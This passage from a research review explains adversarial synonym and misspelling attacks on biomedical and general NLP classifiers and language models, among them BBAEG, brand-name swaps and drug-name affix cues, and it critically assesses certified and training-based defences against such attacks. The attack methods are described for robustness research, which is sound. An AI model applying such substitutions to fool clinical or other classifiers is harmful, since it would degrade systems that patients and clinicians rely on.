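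3. **Numbers.** If that fails too, it writes out numbers, so "Covid19" becomes "Covid nineteen".

Mondal compared the attack with TextFooler and BAE on six models. The table gives the models' accuracy on the tweets. HAN is an older kind of network, SciBERT and BioBERT were trained on scientific articles, and ClinicalBERT was trained on clinical text.

| Victim model | Before | After TextFooler | After BAE | After BBAEG |
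|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| SciBERT | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| BioBERT | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

On the tweets, BBAEG reduced BioBERT's accuracy to 0.37, an attack success rate of 57%, compared with 41% for TextFooler. This was one of BBAEG's best results, 11 points ahead of the better of the two older attacks. Its lead was only one to six points for the other BERT-type models on the tweets and for all BERT-type models on the case reports. Against HAN, it did slightly worse than both older attacks on the tweets.

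Medical training did not protect the models. RoBERTa, trained on general text, lost 25 points on the tweets, while BioBERT lost 49. Mondal suggests that models already trained on a text's vocabulary are more sensitive to small changes in the text, but did not test this explanation.

Two biomedical experts then labelled 100 altered texts per attack and dataset, all from attacks on BERT, and rated the naturalness of each text from 1 to 5.

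| Attack | Correct label, tweets | Correct label, case reports | Naturalness, tweets | Naturalness, case reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85% | 78% | 3.78 | 3.55 |
| BAE | 88% | 84% | 3.95 | 3.89 |
| BBAEG | 94% | 90% | 4.23 | 4.56 |

BBAEG did best on every measure. Raters judged "naturalness" by how similar the text was in meaning to the original and whether its grammar was still correct, so a high score doesn't show that a doctor would take the text for unaltered writing. Mondal also reports no ratings of the original texts, so it is unclear how many of the wrong labels the attacks caused.

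#### Are the replacements good synonyms?

Mondal gives a few handpicked examples. In one, a patient has "a history of pulmonary eosinophilia", a lung condition. BAE replaced "eosinophilia" with "disease" and the drug name "clozapine" with "hydrochloride", so the sentence no longer identifies the condition or the drug. BBAEG used "Loeffler Syndrome" and "clozapinum", which keep much more of the meaning.

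Both substitutes have faults typical of ontology names. Loeffler syndrome is usually a mild, short-lived form of pulmonary eosinophilia, so the new name is narrower. "Clozapinum" is the Latin name for clozapine and would look odd in an English case report.

In another example, "schizophrenia" became "dementia Praecox", a name that psychiatrists gave up in the early twentieth century. A reader today might think that the patient has dementia. The correct label doesn't change, because the sentence still describes a patient who developed rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, during treatment with clozapine. The substitution is therefore a valid test of a model that detects adverse drug events, but it would be a poor test of one that identifies the patient's diagnosis.

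Mondal describes applying the part-of-speech filter only to BERT's fillers, not to the names from the ontologies. The filter would not have caught these problems anyway, since the old and new names are all nouns or noun phrases.

#### What the mix of changes hides

The model's final accuracy under BBAEG doesn't measure how much damage the synonyms do, because the attack also misspells words. In Mondal's pseudocode, the attack tries all three kinds of change on one word before moving to the next. It may therefore misspell the most important word even when a synonym for the second most important one would also have worked.

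Mondal also tested the changes separately on two models. Synonyms alone lowered accuracy by about 35 points on average, and shuffled characters alone, such as "clpazoine" for "clozapine", lowered it by about 38.

Even the 35 points combine two sources, because the synonym step uses ontology names for drugs and diseases and the less reliable words BERT predicts for everything else. Mondal examined how much each source contributes but reports only that replacing whole medical names gives more natural texts. The experts' ratings also combine effects, since they cover the output of the whole attack. The experts found misspelled texts less natural than those with synonyms, so the synonyms alone might have scored higher.

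Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, found a similar balance between the effects of spelling and wording changes. They ran four general-purpose attacks, including TextFooler, on four biomedical models and five tasks. Scores fell by an average of 21 points with character-level changes and 18.9 points with word-level changes. None of the attacks used an ontology, and one took its replacement words from embeddings trained on biomedical articles. Some of the word-level drop may therefore come from texts where the substitution changed the correct answer, particularly in MedNLI, the medical counterpart of SNLI.

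Xian et al. (2024), in *Assessing Biomedical Knowledge Robustness in Large Language Models by Query-Efficient Sampling Attacks*, search for medical terms that work as misleading wrong answers to biomedical questions. The correct answer stays the same, so a replacement term need not be a synonym and may name something quite different from the original. Such an attack can expose weak medical knowledge, but its success rate doesn't measure the effect of synonym substitutions.

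### Replacing every drug or disease name

Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, used a fixed rule to replace the names of chemicals and diseases. A program found each name in a text and replaced it with the most similar or related term in UMLS. It did not query the model or search for the most harmful name.

The first task was entity recognition, in which a model marks the chemicals or diseases in a text. With one version of BERT, the F1 score fell from 0.894 to 0.741 for chemicals and from 0.828 to 0.345 for diseases. A second version gave similar results.

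Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, extended the test to four datasets and nine models, and trained each model ten times to average out chance differences. The table shows the results for BioBERT, which generally did best on the original texts. The typing errors replaced one character in each affected word with a neighbour on the keyboard.

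| Dataset | Original F1 | F1 with new names | Words changed | F1 with typing errors | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 0.937 | 0.770 | 6.5% | 0.745 | 36.1% |
| BC4CHEMD, chemicals | 0.919 | 0.678 | 5.3% | 0.585 | 37.6% |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 0.863 | 0.366 | 9.9% | 0.407 | 36.1% |
| NCBI, diseases | 0.887 | 0.683 | 8.6% | 0.483 | 37.5% |

Synonym substitutions reduced performance nearly as much as typing errors on the first dataset, and more on the third, although they changed far fewer words. This is partly because the substitutions always replaced words that the model had to find, while most of the typing errors were in other words.

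Araujo and colleagues give two explanations for why BC5CDR's disease score fell so far. The more convincing one is that new disease names often look quite unlike the old ones and contain more words, as when "heart conduction disorder" replaced "arrhythmia". A model then has to mark three words instead of one, and standard scoring counts a name as wrong if the model misses either end of it. New chemical names often keep the original word, as in "morphine sulfate" for "morphine". The other explanation is that the swaps changed more words there than in the other datasets, but the difference between 9.9% and 8.6% seems too small to explain why BioBERT lost 58% of its score on that dataset and 23% on the NCBI one.

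Several of these replacements are not synonyms. An arrhythmia is an irregular heartbeat, which can have causes other than a conduction disorder. Morphine sulfate is one salt of morphine. Vitamin E, which replaced "alpha-tocopherol" in another example, is a group of compounds that includes alpha-tocopherol. "Stomach tumor" for "stomach neoplasm" is a much closer match.

However, a false synonym can still be a fair test of entity recognition, because the model only has to recognise that the phrase names a disease, and a heart conduction disorder is a disease. The low scores therefore reflect real errors, but they measure how well a model recognises unfamiliar names in general, not whether it treats two names for the same disease alike.

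#### A task on which scores rose

The 2020 study also included BioSSES, a dataset of sentence pairs whose similarity has been checked by physicians. The researchers replaced the medical terms in one sentence of each pair and measured how well the model's similarity scores still agreed with the reference scores.

| Version of BERT | Pearson, original | Pearson, new names | Spearman, original | Spearman, new names |
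|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on abstracts and hospital notes | 0.832 | 0.844 | 0.744 | 0.774 |
| Trained on abstracts only | 0.829 | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.666 |

The Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, rose for both versions. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the new names made the two sentences in a pair more alike, for example when the second sentence already used the name that the program inserted into the first. This would improve the correlation only if it happened mainly in pairs that the physicians considered similar. In other pairs, it would make the model's scores too high.

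The results were different for the Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranking of the pairs. It rose for one version of BERT but fell sharply for the other, from 0.813 to 0.666. BioSSES is a small dataset, so a few pairs can move either figure. The results show that a swap can change a model's output without making it worse, though they do not establish that synonyms help. A study that counts every changed output as a failure would not detect such cases.

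### Synonyms and different concepts

In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) replaced medical terms with synonyms and, in separate tests, with the names of different concepts. Their model uses a medical article's abstract, along with details such as its title and keywords, to predict what kind of article it is, for example a randomised trial or a case report. The test set contained 33,205 articles.

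The researchers used UMLS to replace 30%, 50% or all of the terms for diseases, drugs, body parts and similar topics. In a sentence about "colorectal cancer", the two kinds of replacement looked like this:

- **Synonym:** "large intestine cancer".
- **Different concept of the same type:** "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV".

The second replacement changes the disease but should not change the correct answer, since a case-control study is still one if it concerns the bladder instead of the bowel. Ming and colleagues wanted to know whether the model relied on an article's topic when it should have relied on words such as "randomized" and "prospective".

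Their main result is an attack success rate of 25.41%, along with a fall in F1 from 0.668 to 0.573. To get these figures, the researchers replaced every term with a different concept, not a synonym, and then also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. They consider the correct label unchanged after these edits, but a random deletion could remove the word that identifies the study design. The term "attack success rate" is also slightly misleading, because the researchers did not search for changes that would fool the model. It is the share of correct labels that the model no longer predicted after the changes.

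Replacing terms with synonyms reduced performance less than replacing them with different concepts. In both cases, performance fell further as the program replaced more terms. When it replaced only 30% of the terms with synonyms, the original model did about as well as versions trained to resist such changes. The paper shows these results in a graph and gives exact figures only for the harshest test, so quoting its headline number as the effect of synonyms would overstate that effect.

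The researchers trained a more robust version by replacing the names of diseases, drugs and other topics with general markers such as "disorder" or "chemical" in half of the training articles. This cut the share of lost labels from 25.41% to 20.55% in the harshest test and left F1 on the original articles unchanged at 0.668. The original model had therefore relied partly on particular medical names, which helps to explain its errors. A synonym can mislead such a model even if it has often seen the new name, because that name may be associated with a different kind of article in the training data, much as Hauser and colleagues found with news topics.

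### Small changes to a medical question

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced terms in questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each replacement was the most similar synonym supplied by BioSyn, the program that links terms to concepts. Alkaeed tested five models on 100 questions and also tried changing sentence structure.

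| Measure | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, synonyms | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the response to the reference answer (BERTScore) | 92.1 | 89.1 | 94.2 | 90.5 |
| Valid responses | 99.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% | 96.2% |
| Valid responses that followed the instructions | 98.9% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 96.4% |

Scores drop by only two to five points for all five models on every measure. None of these measures is accuracy. A response can resemble the reference answer and still name the wrong disease, and Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores often miss negation and the stage of a disease. In one example, the model gave the right diagnosis both before and after the synonym swap, but changed its output labels from the required "answer" to "My answer is". This is a formatting error rather than a medical one, though it would matter to a program that reads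 the output.

Some of the replacements were also wrong. "Fever" correctly became "pyrexia", but "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) became "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. The usual filters would probably accept the second swap.

Two further details make the results hard to interpret. ClinicalBERT and BioBERT fill gaps in text and do not normally write answers, yet the study reports that, without further training, they followed the instructions in about 95% of valid responses to the altered questions. The study also does not report testing a model twice on the same unaltered question. Language models' wording often varies from one run to the next, which may account for some of the three-point difference.

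### Brand names and generic names

The most carefully checked substitutions in this area are drug names. Most medicines have a generic name, such as acetaminophen, and one or more brand names, such as Tylenol. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues used such pairs to build a test called RABBITS in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024). They replaced generic names with brand names in questions from MedMCQA and from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions.

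They began with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm and ended up with 525 pairs. The rejected pairs show what can go wrong even with a curated ontology:

- Some brand names are ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", and a program would replace them wherever they occur.
- Some brands contain several drugs, so the brand name and the generic name of one ingredient are not equivalent. In the other direction, the program turned "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole".
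- Some brands are for animals, or come only as a cream when the question describes an injection.
- Some drugs are also natural substances. "Insulin" can mean the medicine or the hormone that the body produces.

Two physicians reviewed the altered questions and removed any where the new name caused an error or ambiguity. That left 726 questions with roughly two swaps each. No other study in this section checked its replacements as carefully.

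Gallifant and colleagues tested 23 models. Accuracy fell for 21 of them, and the average drop across all 23 was about four percentage points. The table shows a selection of the models.

| Model | Generic names | Brand names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.1 |
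| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models. Some commercial models' scores also look strange. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 97.3% on the original questions, well above the newer and stronger GPT-4o. The results for the open models are more plausible and show larger drops in score.

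Four points is a small effect next to the 49 points that BioBERT lost to BBAEG, but the two numbers measure different things. RABBITS uses one fixed brand name per drug, without checking which name would cause an error. RxNorm lists about three brands per generic drug, so an attack that tried each one would probably find more failures. BBAEG can also use misspellings and words predicted by BERT, which RABBITS excludes.

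#### Did the models memorise the questions?

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized answers to the test questions during training and failed to recall them when the drug names changed. The researchers searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for matching sequences of eight words and found overlaps for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones.

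This evidence does not fit the explanation very well. If swapping drug names hurts models more on memorised questions, MedQA should show the larger losses, but most models lost more on MedMCQA. The researchers think the overlap probably explains this difference. It could, if a model recognises a memorised question by the rest of its wording and ignores the new drug name, but then memorisation would protect the model against the swap instead of causing the loss. The researchers also tested a model trained only on Dolma, which lost three points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. But its MedQA score was only 31%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so the score had little room to fall.

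A version of the smaller Llama 3 model with extra training on medical data scored 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the standard model. But it lost 15 points when brand names were used, while the standard model lost seven. Much of its gain seems to depend on the exact wording of the benchmark.

### Unfamiliar names or unstable judgement?

A model can fail after a synonym swap because it hasn't learned the new name, or because it answers differently even though it has learned both names. Fixing the first problem requires adding knowledge, while fixing the second requires making the model use its existing knowledge more consistently. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

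Brand names for drugs are rarer than generic names in two text collections, Dolma and the Pile. In Dolma, the median generic name in the RABBITS study occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. In the Pile, the medians are 28,074 and 19. Small models may well not have learned many of the brand names.

Gallifant and colleagues asked each model to match brand and generic drug names in multiple-choice questions, and the larger models were right more than 97% of the time. Their failures to match names could still explain part of their losses. If a model fails to match up to 3% of the names and each question contains about two, up to 6% of the questions contain a name it cannot match. To account for all of the larger Llama 3 model's 6.9-point loss, nearly every such name would have to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which is unlikely. Some of the loss therefore probably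 comes from questions in which the model could match every name. Scoring only those questions would test this, but the study does not report doing so.

#### What a drug's name gives away

This may be partly because many generic names have an ending that shows what kind of drug it is. "Propranolol" ends in "-olol", like the names of other beta blockers, but its brand name, Inderal, has no such ending. Replacing a generic name with a brand name can therefore remove information that the model was using.

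Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, show that models use the endings of drug names as clues. They made up drug names such as "dimicillin" by attaching real endings to invented stems. Across ten models, these names drew far more answers that fitted the ending than completely invented words did. For example, models described dimicillin as an antibiotic because real antibiotics such as ampicillin share its ending.

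The researchers then measured how much the ending matters for 653 real drugs. They compared a model's probability of giving the right answer for four names: the real one (RR), an invented stem with the real ending (NR), the real stem with an invented ending (RN), and a wholly invented name (NN). The share due to the ending is

affix score = (p(NR) − p(NN)) / (p(RR) − p(NN))

Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 with only the real ending, 0.2 with only the real stem and 0.1 for an invented name. Compared with the invented name, the real name adds 0.8 and the ending alone adds 0.6, so the affix score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The stem alone adds 0.1, so the stem score is 0.125. The remaining 0.125 appears only when the stem and ending occur together, which suggests knowledge of the particular drug.

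The table sorts the 653 drugs by the largest of these scores for OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. In the first test, the model chose a definition of the drug. In the second, it answered a patient's question, and the researchers measured whether it treated the drug as real.

| Main source of the answer | Choosing a definition | Answering a patient's question |
|---|---|---|
| The whole name | 115 | 172 |
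| The ending | 120 | 80 |
| The stem | 11 | 34 |
| No clear main source | 23 | 33 |
| No reliable difference from an invented name | 384 | 334 |

*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (Ai2, 2026) describes the last row, 51% to 59% of the drugs, as cases in which the model showed no real sign of knowing the drug. That is a fair reading for the first test, but in the second, a model can also end up in the last row by accepting every name as real. Meditron, a medical model, had 474 drugs in that row because it treated even wholly invented words as medicines.

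Ai2 also reports that the model relied more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rare in its training data, but the relation is weak. The correlation between the affix score and the number of occurrences was −0.21 in the first test and a non-significant −0.06 in the second.

A drug name's ending usually indicates the right class, so relying on it often works, but a model may mix up drugs within the class. OLMo gave antazoline the mechanism of naphazoline, and it described seliciclib using trial results and targets from other drugs whose names end in "-ciclib". Swapping only brand and generic names would not reveal this error if the model made it with both names.

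#### Supplying the missing knowledge

Training a model on the substituted names and testing it again can show whether it failed because the names were unfamiliar or because its predictions are unstable. After Araujo and colleagues added texts with swapped names to the training data for entity recognition, BioBERT's F1 score on the swapped disease names rose from 0.366 to 0.819, close to its 0.863 on the original names. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliar names. The improvement may be smaller for names from another source, because the same program made the swaps in the training and test texts.

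Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, supplied the information in the prompt instead. They asked language models about the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines, whose names can be misleading (New Snow Tablets contain no snow). The models tended to take the names literally or to list common herbs. One model listed licorice in 153 of the 220, but only 55 contain it. The models were right about half the time, no better than guessing, when asked whether a list of ingredients matched a medicine. Accuracy rose to 82% when a program added relevant entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia to the prompt, so the main problem was missing knowledge, which the models could use when it was supplied.

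The same method would work for RABBITS. A prompt could state that Tylenol is acetaminophen before the question. If accuracy returned to its original level, the model had either not learned the connection or not retrieved it. If accuracy stayed low, the model's answer depended on the name even when the prompt stated the equivalence.

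## What does a guarantee against word substitutions cover?

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because the search may have missed substitutions that would have changed the model's prediction. Certified robustness requires a proof that no combination of allowed substitutions changes the prediction on a given text. The proof covers only the substitutions in a fixed list, called a synonym table. Most tables consist of embedding neighbours, so they include many words that are not synonyms and omit many that are.

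A program cannot get such a proof by trying every combination of substitutions. Even a ten-word sentence with eight possible substitutes per word has 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, versions, counting the original, and a computer that classified 1,000 of them per second would need about 40 days. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10^31 versions per review for the film reviews in IMDB. Certification methods therefore calculate an upper bound on how far the substitutions could move the model's output, without classifying each version.

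### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues give the model a range of values for each word instead of a single vector. The range for each number in the vector runs from the lowest to the highest value among the word and its substitutes. The program then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. It certifies a text if the correct label scores highest even in the worst case.

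Suppose that word vectors have only two numbers, a and b, and that each word adds a + b − 3 to a review's positive score. "Clever" is (3, 1), "smart" is (2, 2) and "cunning" is (1, 3), so each adds 1. Both a and b range from 1 to 3, so the method has to allow for a contribution as low as 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, even though none of the three words has the vector (1, 1). If the rest of the review adds 0.5, the calculated minimum is −0.5 and the certificate fails, although the real score is 1.5 with any of the three words.

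A failed certificate therefore does not show that the model is vulnerable. To make the ranges tighter, Jia and colleagues train the model to keep the worst case low:

training loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

where κ rises during training, up to 0.8 for the IMDB models. Training also adjusts the word vectors before the program calculates the ranges. If it moved the three words to (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 3), the lowest contribution would be 1, and the review would pass.

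The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model provably classifies correctly under every allowed combination of substitutions.

| Training | Accuracy after genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

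The model's true accuracy against the worst allowed substitutions lies between the two columns. For the model trained with interval bounds, the gap is under one point, so a better search than the genetic attack could lower accuracy by less than one point further. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the attack. However, training with interval bounds reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

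### Random substitution and majority vote

Interval bounds require access to the network's internals and become loose in deep networks. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids both problems by treating the model as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, replaces the words in each copy at random, and returns the label the model gives most often.

Each word has a list of up to 100 related words from which the program draws its random replacements. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the program draws from the list for "movie" instead. The more the two lists overlap, the less the vote can change. For each word, Ye and colleagues find the smallest overlap between its list and the list of any of its synonyms, as a share of the list. They multiply these overlaps across the text and subtract the product from 1 to get q, the largest possible change in any label's share of the vote. An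 attack could take q from the correct label Y and add q to the runner-up Z, so the method certifies the text if

share of votes for Y − share of votes for Z > 2q

For example, if a text has three replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, the product is 0.838 and q is 0.162. The correct label then needs a lead of more than 0.324. A vote of 80% to 20% is enough, but 64% to 36% is not. With ten words that each have an overlap of 0.90, q is 0.65, and even a unanimous vote would fail. Long reviews can pass only because many words have an overlap of exactly 1, including words without synonyms and words in small groups whose members all have the same list.

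On IMDB, the method certified 81.16% of reviews with a convolutional network and 87.35% with BERT. On Amazon reviews, it certified only 24.92% with the convolutional network, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds. The guarantee covers the voting system, not the model inside it. It is also statistical, because the program estimates the vote from a sample. Ye and colleagues suggest a test with a 1% risk of certifying a text wrongly.

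*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts random substitution to ChatGPT-3.5. It reports that an attacker could change an average of 1.58 words in short film reviews and 3.51 words in AG's News texts without affecting the answer. However, before certification, a language model shortens each text to its most important words. The averages apply to the shortened texts, so they do not cover substitutions that change which words the language model keeps.

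CluCERT's proof also has a gap. It assumes that after the program hides a word, it fills the space the same way whether or not an attacker changed that word. This would be true if the filler depended only on the remaining words, but CluCERT draws it partly from synonyms of the hidden word.

### S-GBT and its reported accuracy

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how sharply a network's output can respond to a change in the word vectors. Their method extends the one in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which limits only the slope, meaning how fast the output changes. S-GBT also limits the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. For a single input number that shifts by δ, the formula is

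change in output ≤ M|δ| + ½Tδ²

where M is an upper limit on the slope for any input and T is an upper limit on the curvature. A text would be certified if this change were too small to alter the label.

The second term loosens the guarantee, although Bouri and colleagues say it tightens it. M already limits the slope everywhere, so M|δ| is a valid limit by itself, and the second term only adds to it. With M = 2, T = 1 and δ = 0.5, M|δ| is 1, while the full formula gives 1.125. The curvature term would help if the formula used the actual slope at the original text instead of M. If that slope were 0.5, the limit would be 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Penalising curvature during training may still make a model more robust in practice.

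Bouri and colleagues measured an accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, under one attack, the HowNet attack of Zang and colleagues. The test used 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly. They call the result "certified robust accuracy", but their experiments include no certified accuracies.

The same model classified only 63.3% of the unaltered test questions correctly, so its 90.7% under attack amounts to about 57% of all questions (0.633 × 0.907). The older, slope-only method scored 72.8% on unaltered questions and 67.3% under attack. If that 67.3% also covers only texts the model had classified correctly, the slope-only method gets about 49% of all questions right under attack, and S-GBT's lead shrinks from 23 points to 8. If it covers all texts, the slope-only method is ahead by about ten points. The second reading is plausible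 because S-GBT is the only defence in the comparison that sometimes scores higher under attack than on the original texts.

### What the synonym tables contain

The table compares the word lists used by four defences, including synonym encoding, which the next part explains. Distance here means the straight-line distance between two word vectors.

| Defence | Allowed substitutes | Check in context |
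|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Up to 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours within a set distance | Language model, at test time only |
| SAFER | Counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.8 | None |
| S-GBT | Up to 8 nearest GloVe neighbours within a distance of 0.5 | None |
| Synonym encoding | Up to 10 nearest counter-fitted neighbours within a distance of 0.5 | None |

None of the four uses a part-of-speech filter, and Chiang and Lee found that few embedding neighbours are true synonyms. Even the language model used with interval bounds lets obvious errors through, because it rejects a substitute only if the surrounding passage becomes more than about 150 times less probable (a drop of 5 in the natural logarithm).

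Jia and colleagues quote a review containing the phrase "some of the worst writing and directing of the entire year". The genetic attack, using only allowed substitutes, changed "worst" to "toughest". In another review, it changed "incredible" to "unthinkable" and "did" to "am". A certificate for the first review would guarantee that the label stays negative with "toughest" as well. Tough writing may be demanding rather than bad, so a certified model has to give the same label despite a real difference in meaning. This may partly explain why accuracy on unaltered reviews falls. Jia and colleagues found that the robust model did not fit even its training data well, and they suggest noise from the substitutions as one possible cause.

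The tables also leave out true synonyms. Given the note "She reports shortness of breath", a model may keep its prediction for every listed substitute of "shortness" and "breath" and still fail when "dyspnea" replaces the whole phrase. The certificate does not cover this or most other swaps of multi-word clinical names, because these methods, like the attacks, replace single words.

Words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary have no substitutes, so a model could be certified as robust simply by relying on them. Jia and colleagues prevented this by deleting all such words from the IMDB reviews. On clinical text, the same step could delete rare disease and drug names, which may be the most important words in a note.

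### One code for a group of synonyms

Another way to get a guarantee is to give synonyms the same code before the text reaches the model, so that swapping "film" for "movie" cannot change the prediction. Jia and colleagues considered merging every word with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. This put 19,122 of 50,000 words in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", because a chain of close neighbours can connect words with opposite meanings.

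The synonym encoding of Wang and colleagues makes smaller groups. It goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. If a word has no code, it gets the code of its closest neighbour that has one, or its own form if none does, and any neighbours still without a code get the same one. On IMDB, BERT with this encoding scored 89.5% on the original reviews and 89.3% under each of three attacks. Ordinary BERT scored 92.3% on the originals and between 24.5% and 40.7% under attack. The guarantee is exact within a group, but two neighbours can end up in different groups, and the guarantee does not cover swaps between them.

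Wang and colleagues argue that grouping imperfect synonyms does little harm. When they replaced 10% of the words in news texts with arbitrary words, a classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. But a news article contains many clues to its topic, so the test does not show that grouping is safe where one word can change the correct answer, as in SNLI or a medical record.

For clinical text, a medical ontology could supply the groups. A program would replace both "shortness of breath" and "dyspnea" with their shared concept identifier before classification. Swapping the two terms then could not change the prediction, as long as the program recognised both and linked them to the same concept. This would handle synonyms with different numbers of words, but each linking error would remove the guarantee for that term or merge terms with different meanings.

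### Training on attacked texts

A simpler defence is to add altered texts to the training data with their original labels. This gives no guarantee, and the reported benefits vary. Jin and colleagues found that BERT became more robust after training on TextFooler's texts, whereas Morris and colleagues found no significant change. They also found that training on TextFooler's texts lowered the model's accuracy, while training on TFAdjusted's did not. A likely reason is that many of TextFooler's texts no longer match their original labels, so the model learns, for example, to treat "terribly jointed portrayals" as praise and then makes more mistakes on ordinary reviews.

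The victim model and the dataset also matter. In the study on synonym encoding, Wang and colleagues used PWWS to alter texts equal in number to 10% of the training set. The table shows accuracy under PWWS before and after training on these texts.

| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Convolutional network, AG's News | 37.5% | 52.0% |
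| BERT, IMDB | 40.7% | 52.2% |

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, attribute the small gains to training on too few altered texts, which were generated once, against a model that then changed during training. Their attack estimates the effect of each substitution from the model's gradients instead of querying the model. This makes it about 20 times faster than earlier attacks, so it can generate new texts throughout training. In the comparison by Bouri and colleagues, this defence raised a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack from 0.6% to 63.6%. Some of this gain may come from the method's penalty on differences between the model's outputs for the original and altered texts, rather than from the new texts.

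Training on altered texts may help less when a model relies on the wrong words altogether. In Ming and colleagues' study of medical article types, models trained with medical names masked lost less accuracy than the model with adversarial training alone when the program replaced 50% or 100% of the terms.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested every defence under the same attack constraints to make the comparison fair. An attack could try at most 50 candidates per word and change at most 30% of the words in AG's News or 10% in IMDB. It also had a query limit and had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or above. The defences could not use the attacker's synonym table. The figures below are BERT's accuracy under TextFooler.

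| Defence | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 10.3% |
| Training on attacked texts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 39.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 45.3% |

Training on attacked texts roughly doubled accuracy under attack, though against BERT-Attack on IMDB it rose only from 5.8% to 7.4%. This approach also requires knowing the attack in advance. FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own method, did better against TextFooler without using any synonyms. During training, it shifts the word vectors in the direction that most increases the model's error. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered texts, to 95.1% on AG's News.

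The benchmark also shows how much SAFER depends on its synonym table. On AG's News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 46.6% when it used the attacker's synonyms and 31.8% when it used its own. The two tables overlapped considerably, but the proof does not apply to words outside the defender's table, and real attackers can use any words.

These SAFER results come from averaging the model's scores over the random copies. With a majority vote, as in the original method, accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6%, compared with 31.8% with averaging. Li and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the attack's search. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so a useful substitution barely changes the result and TextFooler cannot detect its progress. A hard-label attack might do better against the vote.

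Fixed constraints make the defences comparable, but these constraints were loose. The benchmark used the same minimum sentence similarity as TextAttack's version of TextFooler, so many of the altered texts had probably changed in meaning. A defence can therefore score well partly by keeping the original label when the correct label has changed. Repeating the benchmark with TFAdjusted's constraints, and asking people to label the altered texts, would separate robustness from insensitivity to changes in meaning.
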